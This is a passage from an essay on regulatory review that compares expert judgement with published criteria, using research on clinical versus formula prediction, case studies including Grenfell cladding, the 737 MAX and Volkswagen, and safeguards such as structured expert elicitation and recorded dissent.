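Psychologists have also compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall judgement from the information about a case. In mechanical prediction, a fixed formula combines the information, for instance by weighting each test result and adding up the weighted results. The predictions are usually about outcomes that become known later, such as whether a patient will relapse.

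Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts with formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. More experienced experts did not do noticeably better against the formulas. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) examined 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found a similar advantage for formulas, about 13% in the most rigorous studies.

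Formulas have the advantage of giving the same answer to the same case every time. Goldberg (1970) showed that this consistency can improve accuracy. He built a formula to imitate the diagnoses each of 29 clinicians had made from patients' personality tests. The formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's own approach consistently.

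The standard argument for expert judgement is that a formula can't deal with unusual facts. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this debate in 1954, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to find too many such exceptions. If they override the formula whenever a case seems special, they lose more from the unnecessary exceptions than they gain from the real ones.

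A reviewer of novel products has a stronger claim to make exceptions, because a new reactor or implant may differ from everything in the data behind the formula. The research also gives less support to replacing reviewers than it first appears to, because the formulas' 10% advantage is an average and experts did about as well in many studies. Researchers could build most of the formulas only because they knew how hundreds of earlier cases had turned out. A regulator has such data for common devices with a patient registry, but not for the first device of its kind.

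Experts also have to supply much of the information that a formula combines. For example, someone has to look at a weld before anyone can score it. The comparisons between experts and formulas concern the last step, in which a person turns many observations into a single verdict. The evidence for human judgement is weakest at that step, which phrases like "adequate protection" and "grossly disproportionate" leave to the reviewer.

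### Reviewers of rare disasters

By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, people who judge the risk of a nuclear accident are poorly placed to develop reliable intuition about it. If a reviewer oversees 100 reactors for 30 years, and each damages its core on average once in 10,000 years, as she believes, she should expect 0.3 accidents and has a 74% chance of seeing none. If the reactors are three times as dangerous as she believes, she should expect 0.9 accidents but still has a 41% chance of seeing none.

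Suppose she began her career thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely. After 30 years without an accident, she should be only about 65% confident that the lower risk is correct. She may well feel much surer, because every year without an accident feels like confirmation, even though most of those years would also have passed without one if the higher risk were correct.

Only very large errors show up quickly. Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery implied fewer than 0.01 failures by the time two had occurred, so it was clearly wrong even without decades of data. If the estimate had been three times too low, the fleet would almost certainly have had no failures in its first 100,000 hours.

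The reviewer's decisions, like the physician's, also affect the evidence she sees about her own judgement. If she rejects a safe design, nobody builds it and she never finds out that she was mistaken. If she demands a third cooling system and no accident follows, she may credit the system and conclude that she was right to demand it, even though there would probably have been no accident without it.

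A formula does not solve this problem. Predicting core damage from a plant's features would require data from many plants with damaged cores, and there are too few. Goldberg's method, which builds a formula from experts' past decisions, needs no accident data, so an agency could use it to make its verdicts more consistent. But if all its reviewers underestimate a hazard, the formula will consistently underestimate it too.

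Reviewers who assess the risk of rare disasters get useful feedback on parts of their work. Operators test emergency pumps regularly, so a reviewer can find out whether her estimate of how often they fail to start was right. Colleagues can check whether she noticed a mistake in an applicant's calculation. We therefore have good reason to trust an experienced reviewer who says that a pump is unreliable or that an analysis has left out a type of failure. We have much less reason to trust her sense that the plant as a whole is safe enough, because nothing in her career has tested it. Agreement from her senior colleagues adds little, since they have learned from the same years without a disaster.

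## How discretionary acceptance and published criteria have failed

Most wrong verdicts stay hidden, but a few do so much damage that a government orders an inquiry, and investigators can then question the reviewers and read their emails. Three well-documented failures involved expert judgement: New Zealand's leaking homes, combustible cladding in Britain and the Boeing 737 MAX. In a fourth, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed a published emissions test by detecting when they were being tested and reducing their emissions.

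People study these cases because they ended badly. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, observe that many regard the New Zealand crisis as a "canonical example" of how not to regulate by performance. Such examples can show how a review fails, but not how often. Suppose reviewers took applicants at their word in 1,000 approvals and two of the products later failed. Investigators would find misplaced trust in both cases, but they would have no reason to open the other 998 files, where reviewers had also taken applicants at their word.

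### New Zealand's leaking homes

On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in construction. Until then, 19 government departments had administered building provisions in more than 30 Acts, and councils had added their own bylaws.

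The new code stated what a building had to achieve. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a published recipe that officials had to approve, or propose an alternative. An official could approve an alternative only if "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building would perform as the code required. The owner could choose whether to use an official from the council or one from a private certifier. Formally, the code combined a broad goal with safe harbours, as many regulators do.

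In 2002, the national Building Industry Authority asked three people to find out why so many new homes leaked. Their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that the guidance on structure was detailed, but the guidance on durability and moisture was thin. An official deciding whether a wall would keep the rain out had no definite criterion to measure it against. People in the industry told the group that inspectors avoided the subject because it was too difficult, and concentrated instead on structure, where they had something to check.

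Officials relied instead on product appraisals by the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ) and on producer statements, written assurances from the companies or professionals involved. They often accepted both without further checks. The law did not require them to inspect a site, and few looked at a wall before the cladding covered it. The group heard several times that this was because inspection fees were too low. Some councils also judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how little time they spent on each inspection.

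Meanwhile, developers were building in a Mediterranean style, with flat plastered walls, no eaves and complicated junctions where water could get in. Frames rotted behind the cladding, and Hunn and colleagues wanted the authority to warn the public that some balconies could collapse. The NZ Herald attributes the problems largely to untreated timber frames and to new kinds of cladding that had accreditation in other countries but performed badly in New Zealand's weather.

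Zuccollo and Hensen cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at $11.3 billion. The estimate does not subtract what builders and buyers saved under the new code, so it cannot show by itself that the old rules were better value.

Large housing companies that built standard, well-tried designs generally did not have these leaks, although they worked under the same code and dealt with the same kinds of official. Weak review seems to have done little harm where builders already knew that a design worked. It did much more harm with new designs, for which the code relied most on an official's judgement.

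The missing criterion probably led councils to reject some alternatives they should have approved and to approve others they should have rejected. Designers complained that alternatives were hard to get approved because every council had its own interpretation. Hunn and colleagues accepted that this happened, but concluded that approval had become too easy to get for cladding.

The responsible minister welcomed the report's finding that no building constructed in compliance with the code had yet leaked. This finding is close to true by definition, since any house that lets the rain in breaks a code that requires houses to keep it out. Any performance-based code can be defended this way. The minister said in Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002) that the problem lay less in the code than in determining when buildings comply with it, but an official's whole job when looking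 at drawings is to determine whether the house will comply.

Hunn and colleagues did not consider the officials a fundamental cause and thought that the industry was looking for a gatekeeper to blame. Poor work by designers and builders had left the junctions badly drawn and badly sealed. Their view is fair, but a review is meant to catch such mistakes, and the officials had no test for them and no quick way to learn about them. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* criticises the weak feedback from local authorities and the lack of clear responsibility for identifying failures.

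The national authority that checked the reviewers may have done no better. *The BIA and leaky buildings* reports North Shore City Council's claim that the authority approved the council's inspection processes in 1995, then severely criticised the same practices in 2003. The Supreme Court decided that the authority had little or no legal liability, so it did not have to pay for such a mistake.

Hunn and colleagues recommended more prescriptive solutions for moisture and durability, and in a supplementary report they asked for more definite criteria for "reasonable grounds". According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, New Zealand adopted a more conservative system in 2004 that was still based on performance. In BRANZ's *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction*, however, people in the industry described continuing leaks in new homes and blamed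 the way the industry operates, which better criteria alone would not change.

### Desktop assessments of cladding

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and 72 people died. The public inquiry's final report, *Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), found no single cause. It also examined the National House Building Council (NHBC), which provided building control for a large number of new buildings. NHBC did not review the tower's refurbishment, and its *Written Closing Submissions on behalf of the National House Building Council* pointed out that nobody involved had used its guidance either. But NHBC approved many other tall buildings with untested walls.

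The law set an open-ended requirement that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. For buildings over 18 metres, official guidance offered two main ways of meeting it. Builders could use insulation of limited combustibility or show that the complete wall had passed a large-scale fire test called BS 8414. A pass applied only to a wall identical to the one tested. Five insulation boards, six panels, four backing walls and three cavity widths make 360 different walls, so the industry understandably wanted a cheaper way to comply.

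Kingspan used a single 2005 test to sell K15, a combustible insulation board. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that NHBC kept accepting K15 in walls other than the one tested because Kingspan was willing to confirm that it was suitable. By April 2014, one of NHBC's project managers was reporting that K15 had been used or proposed on every job over 18 metres that he and his colleagues handled.

That July, NHBC told the government it had no reason to suspect buildings with K15 were at risk, although tests so far had not supported this. The Inquiry objected that NHBC was treating an untested combustible board as safe until a test proved otherwise. NHBC had given the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt, which under the official guidance belonged to the residents.

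NHBC's solution was the desktop assessment, in which somebody estimates how an untested wall would behave from tests on other walls. Its fire engineer, John Lewis, first drafted guidance allowing this within hours of a meeting with consultants, who had said that other reviewers accepted such studies. An industry group, the Building Control Alliance, then adopted the draft almost unchanged. The Inquiry agreed that a desktop assessment can be sound if there is enough accurate test evidence behind it. But the guidance did not state which data an assessor should use, by what method, or with what qualifications. Over the next two years, the requirements became weaker:

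| Date | What a builder could submit for an untested wall | Reason NHBC's staff gave |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | A desktop study by an independent testing body | Some developers could not meet either official route |
| June 2015 | A desktop study by any suitably qualified fire specialist | Testing bodies could not keep up with demand |
| July 2016 | No study at all for three common types of wall | Studies were often poor, and reviewing so many similar ones took too long |

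The Inquiry found no documents from the time to support the reason given for the 2015 change and thought it more likely that NHBC wanted to make approval easier. In 2016, NHBC responded to poor studies by no longer asking for them, although their poor quality was a reason to reject the walls they described.

The 2016 list included aluminium composite panels with a specified fire rating, which the panels on Grenfell Tower supposedly had. Inside Housing's *NHBC should not have written dangerous cladding guidance, former fire engineer accepts* reports that Lewis admitted NHBC had seen no successful test of a wall with such panels. NHBC had inferred from desktop studies that the walls were safe, and those studies were themselves based on inferences from tests of something else. NHBC withdrew the list two weeks after the fire, when the government asked for the test evidence.

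NHBC's staff knew about the problem. In June 2014, they gave Kingspan two weeks to produce new evidence, then let the deadline pass. Lewis told the Inquiry that a change of position would have created a storm in the industry, and that local authorities would have gone on accepting K15 anyway. When NHBC demanded evidence in February 2015, Kingspan threatened to sue. Even then, NHBC exempted projects registered before January 2014, although Lewis conceded that K15 had been no less combustible before that date.

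According to Moore-Bick and colleagues, the government has since banned metal composite panels with plain polyethylene cores from external walls of any height, and has banned most combustible materials from external walls above 18 metres. For those walls, it has largely replaced the reviewer's judgement with a fixed rule.

### Delegated review of the 737 MAX

The regulator had numerical criteria for the Boeing 737 MAX, but which of them applied was a matter of judgement. Under American guidance for airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. The limit for a "major" failure, which the crew can manage with extra work, is about once in 100,000 hours.

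The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds, so it classed the failure as "major" in normal flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

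The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement, but not to the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The crews had faced all of these at once. Because of what it assumed about pilots, Boeing did not class the failure as catastrophic. If it had, the criteria would have required 10,000 times greater reliability, and Boeing could not have relied on a single sensor.

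Many of the people who checked Boeing's work for the FAA were Boeing's own employees. The FAA has long used industry engineers this way because its staff cannot keep up with every technology in an airliner. Spinardi wrote in 2016 that such delegation had not "proved problematic" in aviation. His reasons were that a major accident would badly damage a manufacturer's reputation and that new airliners differ little from old ones. He quotes Downer's view that the FAA quietly assesses the people who build aeroplanes rather than the aeroplanes themselves.

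The crashes weaken both reasons. Fear for its reputation did not make Boeing test its assumption properly. The MAX was the kind of gradual change Spinardi had in mind, a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, and its resemblance to earlier versions made a new function look minor. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the differences as small, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 without simulator training. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and the FAA engineers responsible did not fully understand the change.

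Still, air travel became extremely safe over decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work. The two MAX crashes show that delegation cannot protect the public from an assumption that the manufacturer's engineers share, but they do not show that government engineers with less knowledge of the aircraft would have done better. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf.

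### Volkswagen and Celotex

Volkswagen's diesel cars met a clear numerical limit on nitrogen oxide emissions in laboratory tests, where a driver followed a published pattern of speeds with the car on rollers. The car's software recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

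The laboratory instruments worked and the cars passed, so nobody's judgement was at fault there. Researchers noticed the discrepancy only when they drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. American regulators made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union has since added road tests for new models. These tests are harder for software to recognise because traffic, hills and weather vary.

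Celotex, a competitor of Kingspan, used a cruder version of the same trick to sell its own combustible insulation for tall buildings. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a wall containing the insulation failed the BS 8414 test in February 2014. In May, Celotex tested another wall that also contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, which passed. The test report did not mention the boards. Celotex then advertised the insulation as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres, and contractors installed it on Grenfell Tower.

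A manager who took over the product that October learned about the boards and wrote "WTF?" beside a diagram in her copy of the report. But she did not alert anyone, and the reviewers outside the company had only the incomplete description. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council reviewers, issued a certificate whose key wording, including a typing error, came from a Celotex email.

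Reviewers with discretion did better for a time. NHBC did not know about the hidden boards, but it doubted the test and told a customer that the result did not represent all the product's uses. It rejected the insulation on at least one tall building. In July 2016, however, NHBC added the same product to its list of materials that needed no further study. This published criterion removed some of the protection that sceptical reviewers had provided against a misleading pass.

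Even when a manufacturer did not cheat, a pass could mean little because the published criterion measured the wrong thing. Grange (2024), a barrister, summarises the Inquiry's criticism that small-scale tests, such as those behind the "Class 0" rating, do not provide relevant information on how fire spreads up the outside of a building. The Inquiry found that the large-scale test also had limited relevance.

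### How the failures arose

Spinardi calls the gap in knowledge between regulators and the companies they regulate "expertise asymmetry". The gap forces reviewers to rely on the applicant for data and often for analysis, even when everyone involved is honest. A New Zealand official with nothing to gain from approving a new cladding system still had little choice but to trust an appraisal if he could not assess the system himself.

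Outside advisers do not necessarily supply the independent expertise a regulator lacks. Spinardi notes that in drug regulation they are rarely independent, because they gained their expertise by working in the same field, usually with industry funding. A regulator that delegates review to the applicant's staff gets the best-informed reviewers available, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

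That creates a conflict of interest, which exists whenever a verdict affects the reviewer's own income, career or reputation, even if none of the applicant's money is involved. NHBC had already approved many buildings with K15, so each new rejection would have cast doubt on its earlier approvals. When NHBC reviewed its current projects in 2015, its board chose not to tell previous customers what their walls contained.

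A lasting conflict of interest can lead to capture, where reviewers come to treat the applicant's interests as their own. In August 2014, NHBC asked Kingspan to obtain a letter of comfort from a testing body to protect everyone's position while they waited for results. The Inquiry considered this a basic misunderstanding of NHBC's job, which was to reject unsuitable products. Lewis accepted that "working with" the industry had been corrupting because it undermined reviewers' independence.

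Commercial pressure can spoil a review even when the reviewer has no financial stake in the verdict. An inspector on a fixed fee earns no more by passing a house than by failing it, but earns more per hour by inspecting it quickly. Suppose the fee pays for two hours, and a proper check of the flashings, the strips that keep water out of joints, takes one more. The inspector must either work the third hour unpaid or skip the check. Governments can add to the pressure. Mosley, a former local government manager, lists a political drive to cut construction costs among the causes of the leaking homes.

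A reviewer can also lower the standard gradually, treating each reduction as normal when making the next. The 2014 guidance on cladding still asked for a desktop study of an untested wall. By 2016, NHBC's staff had read so many studies based on the same data that they saw no point in another. Much the same happens in chains of equivalent medical devices, where every product may be only slightly worse than the last. Written criteria do not always prevent this. The cladding standard fell even though NHBC and the Building Control Alliance published their guidance at every stage, leaving a dated record that made the decline easy for the Inquiry to trace.

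Applicants can also improve a test result without improving the product to match. Volkswagen and Celotex did this by deception, but choosing which results to report can be enough. Suppose a wall has a 30% chance of passing a fire test because small differences in assembly affect the outcome. A manufacturer that can run the test five times and show only the best result has an 83% chance of a pass (1 − 0.7⁵). Spinardi points out that manufacturers can keep unfavourable furnace tests to themselves.

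These mechanisms affect judgement and published criteria to different degrees:

| Mechanism | Effect on expert judgement | Effect on published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise asymmetry | Severe, because reviewers need the applicant's data and help in interpreting it | Smaller, because anyone can compare a result with a limit, but the applicant may still supply the result |
| Conflict of interest and capture | Severe, because a lenient verdict is easy to defend when no rule forbids it | Mostly affects the people who write the criteria or run the tests |
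| Commercial pressure | Reviewers check less | Companies seek cheaper tests and weaker limits |
| Gradual lowering of the bar | Hard for outsiders to notice | Possible, but each change leaves a record |
| Optimising for the test | Limited, because applicants cannot be sure what a reviewer will ask | Severe, because applicants know the test in advance |

The ratings are an interpretation of a few cases, and real reviews rarely fit in one column. For example, Boeing used judgement to select a numerical criterion, and NHBC turned its judgements into a published list. Applicants also learn what satisfies a reviewer who has no written criteria. NHBC noticed that builders kept submitting the same desktop study with trivial changes.

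Industry can influence a published criterion before anyone applies it. Siderise makes barriers that swell in a fire to close the gap behind cladding. It worked with a trade association, laboratories and others on a small-scale test for these barriers, published in 2014. Under the test, a barrier had five minutes to close, and most failures before then did not count. Neither this allowance nor the industry's involvement was necessarily improper, since such barriers need time to swell and few people outside the industry knew how to test them. The published test also recommended considering a large-scale test of the whole wall. But regulators who need the industry's help to write a criterion still face the expertise asymmetry when it is written, and the effects then reach every product that passes.

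Designers can also avoid a fixed rule by staying just below its threshold. Britain bans combustible walls on buildings above 18 metres, so a 17.5-metre building falls outside the ban, although the same wall would burn no differently on it. The UK government has since had researchers review the ban's height threshold using modelling and fire experiments.

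## Safeguards on expert judgement

A regulator without a pass mark can still make its reviewers' verdicts more reliable. It can test the reviewers, have other experts check their work, or ask them to commit to a criterion before they see the result. Each safeguard targets a different failure:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structured elicitation | Experts who are confident but wrong | Long preparation and a skilled analyst |
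| Independent second review | Missed flaws and reliance on the applicant | A second set of experts |
| Recorded reasons and dissent | Managers who overrule reviewers unseen | Staff time and risk to the dissenter's career |
| Criteria fixed privately in advance | Moving the pass mark to fit the result | Less freedom to respond to surprises |
| Conditional or time-limited acceptance | Permanent approval on thin evidence | Harm from products that later turn out bad |
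| Published decisions | Different verdicts on similar cases | Copying of bad decisions |

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining the judgements of several experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best known of the versions that test experts first. Before estimating the quantity the regulator cares about, the experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn.

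Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from the US Centers for Disease Control. Inspectors took 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and 48 experts had to estimate how many tested positive for salmonella. Nobody expected them to know the answer, which was 200. Each expert gave a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true number lay below the range and a 5% chance that it lay above. The analyst wants to know whether each expert is well calibrated, meaning that such 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time.

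Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth in only 4 of 10 test questions. If the questions are independent, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse is:

P(4 or fewer) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.00015

That is about 1.5 times in 10,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The expert's intervals are almost certainly too narrow. Better results are harder to interpret:

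| Intervals containing the truth | Chance that a well-calibrated expert does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 26% |
| 7 of 10 | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 1.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.16% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.015% |

Cooke's full test also uses the median. The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the analyst calculates:

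T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability obtained from T using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the ten true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the ranges, T is about 15 and the score is 0.0018. This is higher than 0.00015 because the full test measures any departure from the expected pattern and relies on an approximation. An expert whose true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores 0.83.

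The analyst multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Even if the first expert is twice as informative, the second gets about 230 times the weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.

The analyst then averages the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges would be simpler, but if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the result is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. For the ground beef question, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

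### How well the weights work

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which about three quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. The experts were answering questions from their own fields, so a regulator has little reason to take an untested expert's stated confidence at face value.

The differences between experts also look real. The researchers shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. The real panels' average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, but should have done so in two or three if luck explained the differences.

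Showing that weighting improves the final estimate is harder, because the true answer to the real question usually stays unknown. Early evaluations scored the weighted panel on the same questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticises these evaluations because the method had already been fitted to those questions, and because Cooke's own scoring formula was used to judge which method performed best.

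Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, dealt with the first objection. They set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and the later collection raised this to 42 of 49. The gain came from narrower ranges; on calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43.

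A regulator that wants a usefully narrow estimate has some reason to weight its experts unequally, while one that mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably weight them equally. Cooke co-wrote both evaluations, which still use his formula to compare the panels.

The number of questions limits what any of these tests can detect. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten questions cannot establish whether an expert is calibrated and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation had not used the large body of public data on expert performance. Ten questions easily identify an expert whose intervals contain the truth 40% of the time, but an expert whose intervals contain it 80% of the time would score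 6 or fewer, and so fail at the 5% level, in only 12% of tests.

The answers to test questions may also share a common cause. If all ten questions concern crop yields in the same unusually dry year, one surprise can push every answer the same way and make a good expert score badly. In simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the standard test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrections, but whether an individual expert passes can depend on how the analyst models the relationship between questions.

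The most fundamental objection is that the test questions may not resemble the real one. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, identify this resemblance as one of the method's main assumptions. They prefer questions from the same field about results that will appear soon after the elicitation, and treat past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort. The format of the questions also matters, since a couple of studies found that experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Cross-validation can't remove the objection, because it only shows that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others.

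Suitable test questions for a reactor reviewer might be about how often pumps and valves fail, but estimating core damage also requires imagining combinations of failures that have never happened.

The method also takes time. According to Cooke and colleagues, finding good questions requires deep knowledge of the subject, and finding qualified analysts is even harder. The method answers only factual questions, so it could help the two reviewers of the third cooling system agree on the risk, but not on whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

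### Earthquake studies for nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States and reached very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded that much of the difference came from how each study had collected and combined expert opinion. The NRC published the committee's guidelines in 1997. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the current version.

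The procedure has four levels, so that the effort can match the stakes:

| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team evaluates the existing data and models |
| 2 | The team also questions the scientists who produced or defend them |
| 3 | Those scientists present and challenge each other's models at formal workshops, while a peer review panel follows the whole study |
| 4 | Several evaluators make separate assessments, and a facilitator combines them |

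The procedure separates people who advocate a model from people who evaluate it. A geologist who has spent a career on one fault can argue for her theory at a workshop, but the evaluators must represent the whole range of technically defensible views and document why they gave each model its weight. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC asked owners of plants in the western United States for Level 3 studies, which typically take years and cost millions of dollars.

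The original SSHAC guidelines allow a study to give one dissenter on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, if the wider scientific community would consider the view that unusual. This protects the study from an eccentric panel member, but not from a mistake the whole field shares. Under Cooke's method, the same dissenter could get most of the weight by doing best on the test questions.

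The accuracy of SSHAC studies is hard to check because they estimate shaking that a site may experience only once in 10,000 years or more. The case for them is that they address the procedural faults behind the conflicting studies of the 1980s and leave a record that later scientists can criticise.

### A second opinion

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is the best-established second reviewer in nuclear power. Its members, up to 15 outside experts, review licence applications and safety questions separately from the NRC's staff and report to the commissioners, who may reject their advice.

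In 1956, the committee advised the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that there was too little information to be confident that Fermi 1, a proposed fast reactor near Detroit, would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the committee's letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring its reports to be public. The committee still had no power over permits, but the public could now see when the commission went against its advice. Fermi 1 had a partial fuel meltdown in 1966, without significant harm outside the plant.

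Reviewers also use second opinions to save time. If independent peers have already examined a plant's risk assessment, NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* allows the staff to skip an in-depth review and concentrate on key assumptions and the peers' concerns. The peer review then replaces part of the official one, so the staff may not catch a flaw the peers overlooked.

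In Britain, the company that writes a nuclear safety case also arranges the first checks on it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects specialists who did not prepare the case to assess it, and each site licence requires a nuclear safety committee to advise the company on important proposals. If the company intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR why. ONR's inspectors then decide which parts of the case to examine themselves.

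A second reviewer is useful only if she does her own thinking. Suppose each reviewer overlooks a serious flaw 20% of the time. If the two work independently, both overlook it 4% of the time. If the second simply adopts her colleague's conclusion in half of all cases, the figure is 12%:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

The extra review also makes false rejections more common. If either reviewer can block a product, and each independently objects to 10% of good ones, together they block 19% of good ones.

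A second opinion can easily miss an error. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed on the match, but Spanish police then identified another man. The later examiners knew what the first had concluded, and a fingerprint is far simpler to check than a reactor. In British military aviation, an independent adviser supported the safety case for the Nimrod patrol aircraft even though it left many hazards unresolved. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight and all 14 people aboard died.

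Randomised evidence on outside review comes mostly from other fields. The King County trial found that inspecting alongside a colleague increased detections. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, recruited 336 prominent scientists to comment on randomly selected applications at the US patent office. Examiners there have about 19 hours per application, and the outcome depends heavily on which examiner gets it. Those who received comments searched more, cited more scientific literature and granted fewer patents in the first round.

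But the effects were weaker than earlier writers had predicted, and the project took three years. The research team had to spend a lot of time rewriting the scientists' comments into a form examiners could legally use. A regulator that hires outside experts should therefore budget for staff to do this rewriting. The trial measured only what examiners did, so it does not show how many of the extra refusals were correct.

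### Reasons and dissent on the record

When reviewers write down their reasons, a manager who overrules them has to respond to those reasons. When the FDA approves a new drug, a 2007 law requires it to publish its main review documents, including a summary of disagreements within the review team. Managers may not alter a reviewer's finished scientific review, but they can record their disagreement in a separate document.

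Published reviews also let outsiders check what companies say elsewhere. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, about half, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. Companies had left most of the unfavourable trials unpublished or presented them as successes, which doctors could not have known from the journals alone.

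The FDA published much less about the drugs it rejected than about those it approved. It kept most of its rejection letters confidential until 2025, when it began to publish them. That secrecy made false rejections harder for outsiders to study than false acceptances.

At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". The objection goes to a panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel examines the objection and writes a report. A senior manager then rules on the objection, and the employee can appeal. NRC policy prohibits retaliation, and the agency can publish the file if the employee agrees.

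Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes in its licence. Peck argued that the plant should shut until its owner had shown that the safety equipment could withstand that shaking. The NRC replied that the plant had already been analysed for a stronger earthquake, which was also in its licence. It rejected his opinion and then his appeal. Much of the dispute was about which earthquake was the right criterion. Both arguments are now public, so anyone can read and judge them.

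Dissenting through a formal procedure can still damage a career. Some NRC employees who filed dissenting opinions have said they suffered for it, and colleagues who expect the same will keep quiet. A small number of filings may therefore mean either that staff agree or that they are afraid to dissent.

### The eteplirsen decision

In 2016, the FDA published records of a conflict between its reviewers and Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, over the drug eteplirsen. Sarepta made the drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most die young.

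Sarepta's main clinical trial had only 12 patients. To get accelerated approval, the company had to show an effect on something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, in this case dystrophin, but did not have to prove that boys benefited. The law sets no minimum size for that effect. In a later study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, thought this increase far too small to matter. He also distrusted Sarepta's comparison of treated boys with untreated boys from earlier records, because walking-test results depend partly on motivation and on who takes part. He called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" that would give families false hope, expose boys to the risks of weekly infusions and lower the standard for later drugs. An advisory committee had narrowly voted against the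 company.

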